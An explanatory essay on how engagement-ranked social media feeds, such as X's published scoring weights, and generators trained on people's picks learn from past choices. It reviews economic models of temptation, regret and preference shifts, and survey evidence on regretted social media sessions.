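# What engagement-optimized feeds show about training AI on people's choices

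## How feeds and AI generators learn from past choices

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. On social media its output is the feed, the scrolling list of posts a person sees on opening the app. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, and early Twitter and Instagram worked that way. Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X (as Twitter is now called) order most of what they show with machine-learning models trained on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement*, a research summary for the Integrity Institute, an association of platform-safety workers, that platforms generally pick for each user the items most likely to draw a click, a reply or a repost.

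AI models that write text and code also learn from people's choices, such as which of two answers a person prefers or which suggested line a programmer accepts. Feeds have a much longer record. Billions of people have used them for years, so researchers have had time to study what happens when a model learns from people's choices and then selects what they see next.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

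X publishes its ranking code, which gives outsiders an unusually close view of how its feed works. Its engineers released the current design on 20 January 2026 and promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation X (2026) issued with its May release describes what happens when a user opens the For You feed.

The system first gathers candidate posts. A store named Thunder returns recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model named Phoenix searches beyond those accounts. It turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers of the same length, then retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a third-party reading of the code X released in August, puts the pool at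 a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown. Instagram works on a similar scale. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* (2026) describes a lightweight model that cuts the available posts to about 700, after which heavier models score about 500.

The system next predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, which its engineers adapted from the language model Grok-1. Based on what the user has liked, replied to and shared, the network estimates the probability of each possible response to a post: liking it, replying to it, reposting it, clicking on it, following its author, marking it "not interested", muting or blocking the author, or reporting it. X's engineers say they have removed all the hand-built rules about what makes a post relevant, so the network learns relevance from engagement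 records alone. Instagram's predictions include how likely a user is to skip a post, to send it to a friend, and to keep spending time in the feed after seeing the first post.

A short formula turns the probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

The model learns the probability of each action, and people at the company set the weights based on their judgment of what each action is worth. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights from X's release of 13 August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report.

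Take two invented posts, both from accounts that the user follows and that do not follow back. Post A is a hiking club's photograph of a mountain hut. Post B is a columnist's jibe about a local planning dispute. Suppose the model makes these predictions for one user:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 4% | 0.020 |
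| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.173 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.082** | | **0.104** |

The feed ranks the jibe above the photograph. This user is three times as likely to like the photograph as the jibe, and four times as likely to dismiss the jibe as the photograph, but replies and copied links outweigh likes and dismissals.

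The weight for a report, 234, multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post. On average, that probability is more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like, so with a small weight, reports would never affect the order of posts. In August, people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 is 468 times the weight for a like, 0.5. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this.

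After adding up the scores, the system makes several adjustments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, which would lower Post B's score to 0.078 and put it below the photograph. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. The system may also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives the post a chance to be seen and X some data on it.

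As the user scrolls, the company logs which posts appeared, in what position, and what the user did with each. These records become the next round of training data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded actions, and the updated model ranks the next feed. But the log holds responses only to posts that an earlier version of the system showed, so the company cannot tell from it whether anyone would have wanted a post that nobody saw.

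### How the weights move

The most recent release that an outside reader has described dates from about the start of December 2026. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". The penalty has grown at every step in Mick's list, from −43.2 in August through −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07. If we put the two December weights into the table above and change nothing else, the photograph scores 0.095 and the jibe 0.062, which reverses their order even though users' behavior and the predictions are the same.

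Comparisons over longer periods show larger changes. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In August 2026 a reply counted for as much as five. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often change such weights. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick found that the formula already included a score for finishing a video, with a weight of zero.

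The December code also contains labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not find the final switch for this in the public code, so X may not have turned it on. Even so, X has built a way to discount some of its users' choices because of how authors obtained them. Replies stop being decent evidence of interest once authors learn that replies are rewarded.

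Published code is useful, but it doesn't fully explain how a feed works. Social Media Today points out that the 2023 release was only a partial listing. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes researcher Gregor Wiedemann as saying that the transformer-based version is less transparent than it first appears. Anyone can read the weights, but the model's predictions about which users will reply depend on a vast set of learned numbers, and no single line of code explains them.

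### Amortized choice

A feed can rank Post B above Post A without anyone having compared the two, because it bases the order on earlier choices by this user and millions of others.

Machine learning has a name for the difference. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, the researcher Beren Millidge separates systems that work out the best answer afresh in each situation from systems that learn a general mapping from situations to answers. A chess program that searches through possible moves is a direct optimizer. An amortized optimizer has studied many examples and applies the pattern. In symbols, where *s* is the situation, *a* an action and *U* the value of the result:

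direct: choose the *a* that makes *U*(*s*, *a*) largest, computed when *s* arises

amortized: output *a* = *f*(*s*), where training has fitted *f* to many earlier cases

The word "amortized" comes from accounting. Learning *f* takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use, as a summary on the Alignment Forum explains. Amos's *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes amortized methods that can solve recurring problems many orders of magnitude faster than methods that start from scratch.

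Amortized choice applies this idea to human decisions. A model learns from people's past choices and applies the pattern to new cases without asking anyone. It can pick the best thirty-five posts from several thousand, more than anyone could read, and it can draw on what similar users did with similar posts. But a person choosing now can also take into account that it is late, that they have an exam in the morning, or that they have read enough about planning disputes this week. The model can use such facts only if the log contains some sign of them.

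The contrast is one of degree, since people also rely on stored patterns. Millidge notes that cognitive scientists find both kinds of process in humans. Scrolling through a feed is probably closer to habit than to deliberation, so a model trained on that scrolling learns the habit.

A ranked feed also combines amortized predictions with a small direct search, because it sorts the candidates to find the highest score. Millidge expects an amortized system to stay close to the behaviour in its training data, but sorting selects the extremes, including posts that score high only because the model made a mistake.

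### What a choice is evidence of

Economists have long treated choices as a guide to what people want. Paul Samuelson laid the foundations of revealed preference theory in 1938. In this theory, if a person takes *x* when *y* was also on offer, the choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. If the person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them as following a single ranking of the options and use that ranking to predict new choices, without claiming anything about what goes on in the person's head.

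Learning from past choices is a method of prediction. To conclude that people are better off with what they chose, we must also assume that they choose what is good for them by their own standards. Economists have often made this assumption, for respectable reasons. People give up money or time when they choose something, but they give up nothing when they answer a survey, and their answers may be careless or flattering. Deferring to people's choices also means that nobody has to decide what is good for others.

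Engineers also have practical reasons to use engagement data. It arrives within seconds, covers every post shown and doesn't require anyone to fill in a form. In its account of the Facebook feed, Meta says that sharing a post can indicate that a person found it valuable, so a prediction of sharing is a useful signal of value. The company acknowledges that no single prediction is a perfect gauge, and it combines more than 100 prediction models with the aim of long-term value. Another reason is retention, the tendency to keep returning over weeks or months. Cunningham reports that, in platforms' experiments, retention is consistently higher among users with engagement-ranked feeds than among users with chronological ones.

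Companies can also ask people what they want, and the answers are called stated preferences. Facebook, for example, also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict the answer for other posts. A company that collects enough stated preferences can therefore amortize them, just as it can amortize clicks.

Welfare, or how well off a person is, differs from both kinds of preference. Researchers judge it by the person's own considered view or by measured wellbeing, such as a score for life satisfaction or depression. Preferences and welfare can differ for reasons that include habit and temptation. For example, someone might watch short videos until one in the morning (revealed preference), say at breakfast that they would rather have slept (stated preference), and feel low all day (measured wellbeing).

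### Generators trained on picks

A proposal generator is an AI model that produces options, such as text, code, images or plans, for a person to choose from. For example, a coding assistant suggests the next few lines, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. A chatbot shows two drafts, and the user selects one. The system logs each choice, and companies already train some deployed assistants on such records.

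The usual method runs through a reward model, a model trained to predict which output people will prefer. Its training data consists of pairs of outputs with a record of which one a person picked. It assigns each output a score *r*, and a standard formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, it predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and if the gap is 2 points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the recorded choices. The developer then has the generator write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the whole procedure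 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A developer could also leave the generator unchanged, have it write twenty answers to each request, and show only the one with the highest score. A commenter on Millidge's post uses this filtering method to illustrate direct optimization and RLHF to illustrate amortized optimization. Filtering requires a new search for every request, while RLHF does the optimization during training, so the generator can afterwards produce a good answer in a single attempt. A feed resembles the filter because it scores existing items and shows the highest-scoring ones. RLHF changes the generator itself, so the way it writes reflects people's past choices.

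| | Ranked feed | Generator trained on picks |
|---|---|---|
| Where options come from | Posts by other users | The model's own output |
| What the company logs | Posts shown, their position, actions, time spent | The request, the proposals shown, the pick, any edits |
| What the model learns | How likely this user is to take each action | Which outputs people tend to pick, and how to produce them |
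| What staff decide | The weight of each action | Which picks count, and how hard to train on them |
| Who decides at the moment of use | The system sets the order; the user reads, taps or leaves | The model writes the proposal; the user accepts, edits or rejects it |

Some of these differences favour the generator. Accepting a block of code is more deliberate than pausing over a post, and the programmer can run the code to see whether it works. The user also came with a task and can judge the output against it.

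Other differences count against it. A feed can promote an angry post only if somebody has written one, but a generator can produce the kind of thing users have tended to pick. Authors adapt to feeds too, as X's labels for reply-bait suggest, but that takes them time and effort, whereas a generator adapts through training. The generator's user also sees very few options, often just one, so most of the selection happens before any proposal reaches the screen, and the user judges only what is left.

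Two questions remain. When a model applies what it learned from people's choices to new cases, do the results serve those people, either in their own considered view or in measured wellbeing? And does the answer for feeds also hold for generators, where the model writes the options and a person must still approve them?

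## Models of why people choose what they do not value

Choices are a poor guide to welfare if people sometimes choose things that, on reflection, they do not want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host notices and refills it. The guest may be pleased, or may have hoped someone would put the bowl out of reach.

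Kleinberg and his co-authors model a company that cares only about making users happy. The company cannot observe happiness, so it looks at how long people stay, and for some kinds of content it still makes users worse off. Critics of social media often blame the pursuit of advertising revenue, but this result means that changing how platforms earn money would not be enough to solve the problem.

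### Two systems in one user

The user in the model sees one item after another, and two decision-makers share control. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item it has just seen. Psychologists use the same names for two kinds of thinking, but here they are just labels for a thoughtful self and an impulsive one. Four quantities describe the situation:

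- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating.

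A session has two parts. In the first, system 2 is still interested. The user sees one item, then a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, for an average of 1/(1−*q*) items. Each item adds *v* to the session's value and subtracts *W*.

In the second part, system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. There is one extra item with probability *p*, a further one with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1−*p*). These items have no value to system 2, and each still costs *W*. Adding the two parts gives:

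expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

expected net utility = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *W* × *p*/(1−*p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It knows how system 1 behaves, and it stays away if the expected net utility is below zero.

Suppose that *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. The first part of the session then lasts ten items and brings a net gain of 10, and the rest depends on *p*:

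| *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | – | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

As the company makes its content more moreish, sessions grow from 10 items to 20, at which point users gain nothing from their visits. If the company goes any further, they leave altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only *p* changes, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero. They compare the sudden exit to that of people who announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

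The company cannot tell from average session length which situation it is in. If *p* stays at 0.5 and *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.944, the average session is also 19 items long, but the net utility is 17 instead of 1.

In the model, a feed does not leave people worse off than having no feed, because system 2 foresees the unwanted items and stays away once they outweigh the others. Users still lose the value that a better feed would have given them. Real users may underestimate how long they will scroll, in which case they could keep coming back with *p* above 10/11 and lose on every visit. Experiments that limit social media use could test whether they do. The model also leaves out habit, since a user's tendencies stay the same however much they scroll.

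### When more engagement means more welfare

A company sets *p*, *q* and *v* only indirectly, through its choices of topic, length and format. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* it can achieve the content manifold, after the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents. The shape of this manifold determines whether longer sessions are good news.

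If the company can raise only *v* and *q*, while *p* stays at zero, longer sessions mean happier users. The paper's analogy for this kind of content is salad. If the company can raise only *p*, longer sessions mean less happy users, as in the table.

The quantities will often move together, since a funnier video is both more enjoyable and harder to put down. Let *v* = 2 + *p*, and keep *W* and *q* as before. Net utility now rises to a peak of 14.7, when *p* is about 0.68 and the average session is about 12 items. It then falls as sessions keep growing, and reaches zero when they average more than 29 items. The company would serve its users best by stopping at about 12 items, but it could not identify that point from its record of session lengths.

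If the content that holds people longest is not the content that serves them best, it must have either a higher *p* or both a higher *q* and a lower *v*. The second case can occur even when system 1 plays no part. For example, a tutorial might have ten parts worth 2 each, and a padded version twenty parts worth 1.3 each. If *p* is zero and 1 is subtracted per part for the user's time, the padded version doubles the session and cuts the net utility from 10 to 6.

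In this model, maximizing session length lowers users' utility only slightly if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.05, values lie between 1.98 and 2.02, and the best session for the user averages ten items, the theorem limits the loss to about 0.5, out of a net utility of about 10. A defender of engagement ranking could therefore accept the whole model and argue that a particular platform's content meets these conditions.

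To find out, a company needs more than session lengths. It can survey people after sessions and see whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. But this test can miss a problem. In the table's row for *p* = 0.9, expected net utility is 1 at any session length, so a survey would find no relationship between length and satisfaction even though nearly half the items are unwanted.

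The number of visits is also informative, because system 2 controls the decision to visit. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, moreishness is a likely cause. By the same reasoning, the higher retention that Cunningham reports for engagement-ranked feeds is evidence that users value them, and better evidence than time spent.

A company can also insert breaks, which the model treats as items with low value and low moreishness that do nothing to satisfy the wish for more. Suppose breaks with no value and no pull on system 1 replace a tenth of the items. At *p* = 0.9, the average session shrinks from 19 items to about 15, and net utility rises from 1 to 4.6. At *p* = 0.5, net utility falls from 9 to 8.1. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, that suggests the content was keeping them there against their wishes.

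Users can try to correct the feed themselves by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. In this version, system 2 decides whether to open an item, system 1 decides how long to stay with it, and the algorithm maximizes time. Some users get more reward from item *b*, but item *a* holds everyone longer. When the algorithm's beliefs lean heavily towards users who do prefer *a*, refusing *a* is worthwhile only for a user who looks ahead more than this number of steps:

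reward of *b* / (reward of *b* − reward of *a*)

If *b* is worth 10 and *a* is worth 5, the user must look more than two steps ahead to refuse *a*. If *a* is worth 9, they must look more than ten steps ahead, because each time they refuse it they give up nearly as much as they stand to gain later. Users with less foresight open *a* every time, and the algorithm keeps showing it to them.

A button that signals disinterest and takes little effort to press makes this easier. If *a* holds users twice as long as *b* and the effort of pressing the button is set at 0.5, the ten steps fall to six. The "not interested" option on X, which has a large negative weight, is one such signal. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has fully learned how users behave, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real feed.

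### Temptation and enrichment

On YouTube or Netflix, people also choose which item to watch. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two properties. Enrichment is the value that a person gets from consuming it, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both can differ from one person to the next. People pick the option with the highest choice score:

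choice score = λ × enrichment + (1−λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include something away from the platform, called the outside option.

A platform should not simply recommend the most enriching items, because a recommendation helps only if people take it up, and whether they do depends on their alternatives. One researcher ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

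The paper describes one person who might otherwise gamble online and another who should be revising for an exam. The numbers below are invented, with λ at 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on language models | 8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Popular-science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Gambler's outside option: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
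| Student's outside option: revision | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

If the platform offers the talk, the gambler ignores it and gambles, but if it offers the popular-science show, the gambler watches and gets an enrichment of 6. The talk is the best recommendation for the student because it is easy to turn down, so the student goes back to revising and gets an enrichment of 10. The show would reduce that to 6.

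Adding the cat video to either person's list would do harm, since both would pick it and get 1. In standard theory, an extra option cannot hurt because people can ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues find a related effect of menu length. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching system 1, a menu of five has a 67% chance that at least one will. A longer menu also gives system 2 better options, but the menu that maximizes engagement tends to be longer than is best for the user.

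Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple rule is optimal if the platform has enough information about its users. In each round, the platform recommends the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, counting what the person gets if they turn the item down and do something else. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to outings, where a bad suggestion also wastes travel time. One of their rules allows a recommendation only if the benefit to the person is sufficiently likely to outweigh the burden of travel. Otherwise, the system can recommend something safer or recommend nothing.

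Platforms cannot determine how enriching an item is from clicks alone, because a click reflects both enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues therefore combine clicks with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it, since rating usually involves more reflection. An item that people choose far more often than one would expect from its ratings is then probably tempting. The platform also needs to know roughly how enriching people's outside options are, which it could learn from short surveys.

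The separation depends on that assumption about ratings. If people give high ratings to things they think they ought to like, the method will count those ratings as enrichment. *Lawrence of Arabia* could be an example. The author may have wanted to see it and kept giving in to other things, or may mainly have liked the idea of having seen it.

A simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items compared the new rule with four other recommenders, which ranked items by enrichment alone, temptation alone, predicted ratings, or predicted clicks. The new rule gave users the most enrichment in every scenario, including those where it had to estimate its inputs from past data. How well the other four did depended on users' alternatives to the platform. When those alternatives were more tempting and less enriching than the platform, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept users away from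 them.

They then used MovieLens, a database of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were shown and passed over, so they reconstructed this from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that ratings measure enrichment exactly, and then simulated the viewers' choices. The new rule again performed better, but the simulation was built on the same assumptions as the rule. The test therefore shows that the calculation works on data of realistic size, but not that actual viewers would be better off.

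### Feeds that change what people want

In the models so far, people's tastes stay fixed while the feed learns about them. But a feed can also change people's tastes and then learn from the changed ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them or people who hold them respond more predictably. A system trained to maximize engagement over a long period can score higher by moving people towards those tastes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever raises total engagement.

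The researchers simulated users who started with similar tastes and drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Some tastes made users' choices less random, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction.

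They judged the chosen items by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes users started with, and the tastes users would have developed if the feed had shown items at random. The last is a rough stand-in for how people would have changed without a recommender.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
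| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but the items it showed users had slightly negative value by the tastes those users started with. A company looking only at engagement would have chosen this recommender. The third recommender did much better on the two right-hand columns, unsurprisingly, since its training rewarded all three measures equally. The more useful result is that it got only 8% less engagement than the short-sighted recommender, though about 30% less than the unpenalized long-term one.

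Carroll and colleagues also showed that a company might anticipate such shifts before releasing a new recommender. They trained a model on the simulated users' past choices and used it to predict how tastes would change under recommenders those users had never used. But they designed the simulation so that a recommender would do better by shifting users' tastes, and they say the results may not carry over to real users. The simulation shows that this incentive can exist, but not how often it leads real feeds to shift users' tastes.

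The result complicates the case for retention. If tastes are fixed, a person's decision to return is better evidence of welfare than the length of a session. But a system trained to bring people back has a longer horizon, so it is rewarded more for changing what they want. Users may return because the feed suited the tastes they already had, or because it changed their tastes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a later paper (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), gives a small example of the problem. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he values that first step at −100. But seeing them makes him a believer, and he values each later step at +100. Over ten steps the total is +800, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him.

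Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep feeding them to him under the same rule and get no credit for helping him out of them. We also cannot tell from the numbers alone which changes are bad. If the example were about difficult music that Bob comes to love instead of conspiracy theories, the arithmetic would be identical, and many people would be glad of the change.

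Users can partly defend themselves against a feed's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that a feed influences them and cut back on what they consume. In the model, cutting back prevents or limits unwanted shifts in opinion while leaving people some benefit from the platform. Like the users in Shirali's model, they need to notice what is happening and act on it.

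### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. Anwar and colleagues define enrichment loosely, as whatever people genuinely wish to optimize. Both approaches rely on some version of the person to judge what is good for them, and neither proves that the reflective self is the right version.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of thinking in behavioural economics generally. When people choose inconsistently, economists often treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that economists can describe the shell in detail but have no account of how the agent inside is supposed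 to think.

In their examples, people's choices conflict and neither choice looks like their true preference. In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference seems irrational, but it is not clear which price is wrong.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of feeds, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose just after lunch. Both groups were planning a week ahead, so neither was giving in to a snack in front of them. Hunger seems to have affected even their plans, so defining the true self as the one that plans is not enough.

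People's judgements about their own lives have a similar weakness. Infante and colleagues cite research showing that reported life satisfaction depends partly on what a person happens to be thinking about when asked. A survey answer is a considered view, but may not be the only one the person would give.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions these criticisms and denies that the approach needs an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one. Her concern, knowledge and regret make it reasonable to conclude that she would rather not binge. A similar argument applies to someone who scrolls late at night, regrets it, and has set a time limit on the app. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that the example still relies on an inner agent.

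A defender could instead define a person's corrected preferences as those they would have if their aims, beliefs and intentions were consistent with each other. This requires no hidden agent, but it leaves open which aim should change. The late-night scroller could become consistent by giving up scrolling or by no longer minding the lost sleep. Hausman's approach works best when most of the evidence about a person agrees, as it does in the example but not in the snack experiment.

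The two-systems model's claim that average session length cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted items holds however this dispute is resolved, since it requires only that people sometimes keep scrolling after they would have preferred to stop. But the dispute does affect the size of the loss. In the case where *p* = 0.9, the model gives the nine unwanted items no value. If the momentary pleasure of each counts for 0.5, net utility is 5.5 instead of 1. If it counts for more than 1, the additional scrolling is a benefit.

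If it is unclear which self is the true one, a designer who overrides people's clicks for their own good may be imposing the designer's taste. Infante and colleagues observe that paternalism sounds more acceptable when its advocates describe it as correcting what people themselves would consider mistakes. A parent who rations a small child's chocolate overrides what the child really wants, without claiming to correct a mistake of that kind.

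One reply is that somebody has to decide the order of a feed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make this argument about a cafeteria, where customers tend to take the most prominently displayed food. The director cannot simply defer to customers' preferences, because those preferences depend partly on the display. Ranking by clicks likewise favours the side of the user that clicks, so it is not neutral, but it does not follow that the designer should favour the reflective side instead.

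Anwar and colleagues say that their system serves one of the user's own selves and imposes no outside values. They suggest letting people choose at the start between this system and an engagement-based recommender. They predict that people would always choose the new system, because the reflective self makes that decision. The prediction assumes that the two-self picture is right, and a platform could test it by offering the choice. Offering it would also answer much of the objection that the system is paternalistic, whichever feed people pick. The snack experiment is a reason to ask more than once, since people may answer differently at lunchtime and at midnight.

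Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and they reject the search for a single true self. They review evidence that all of these layers change and that people form them partly through the tools they use. On this view, a designer should check how a system alters people's preferences over time, whether people endorse the changes on reflection, and whether there are limits that prevent manipulation.

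Such checks are difficult to turn into something a system can optimize. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some influence that people would object to, or was so cautious that the best action in many situations was to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

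## Surveys of regretted use and of what people want from feeds

The models above describe people who keep scrolling when they would rather stop. Pollsters and researchers have asked users how they feel about their use and what they would prefer.

In general polls, people are lukewarm about social media. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 adult American citizens whether various technologies had affected their own lives positively or negatively (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). For social media, 35% answered positive, 30% negative and 32% neither. For smartphones, 65% answered positive and 13% negative. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,051 adults on 11 and 12 June (*Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies*, 2026). Nine in ten used social media, and almost half wanted to cut back. Some 43% thought the drawbacks of social media outweighed the benefits, and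 22% thought the opposite.

Someone who wants to spend less time on a feed may still benefit from most of their use. To find out which use people regret, researchers have asked them about individual sessions.

### Which sessions people regret

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, followed 29 Android users for a week on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk. They logged which features people used, surveyed them about regret during the week and interviewed them afterwards. Short recommended videos kept people watching "just a bit more", which closely resembles the moreishness in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Suggested posts next to Instagram's search function sidetracked people who had come to look for something. But people also regretted checking posts from accounts they followed. They did this out of habit, and it soon stopped being rewarding.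 A chronological feed could encourage that habit too.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues studied 17 Android users in the United States in July and August 2024. When participants opened an app, they chose their reason from a short list, and software then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, they reviewed the screenshots and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

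Across 3,946 sessions, participants felt most regret when they had opened an app with no specific goal, next most when they had set out to browse social media, and least when they had wanted to get something done. Sessions meant for browsing social media had an average regret score of 3.95, just below the midpoint of the scale, but a median of 5, so participants regretted at least half of them to some degree. The average was 2.87 for sessions that participants meant for communication and spent entirely on it.

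When people opened an app to talk to someone, more than 60% of the screenshots from their sessions showed other activities. Yet their average regret rose only to 3.02 when they turned to those activities. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who have sent the message they came to send are fairly satisfied, even if they scroll afterwards.

Findings on session length seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues found that length helped to predict regret. An earlier study of 86,402 sessions of app use, by Lukoff and colleagues, found that length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did matter, and they found passive browsing of social media the least meaningful.

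*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), which summarises that study, offers a way to reconcile the two results. The researchers collected reports on 1,445 social media sessions over seven days from 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. People regretted long sessions mainly when they had not planned them. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using a productivity app, when they had something better to do.

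These results fit the two-systems model, in which a 19-item session can be nearly all wanted or nearly half unwanted. The evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because it comes from a few dozen people. The measured gap also depends on what participants thought they had intended, and someone who regrets an hour on Instagram may be quick to conclude they had meant to stay for ten minutes.

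### Recommended content and content people looked for

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 34,313 screenshots of social media use by activity. Its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time. Participants felt most regret after sessions they spent mainly on recommended content or reading comments. They felt less after viewing posts from accounts they followed, and even less after searching or messaging.

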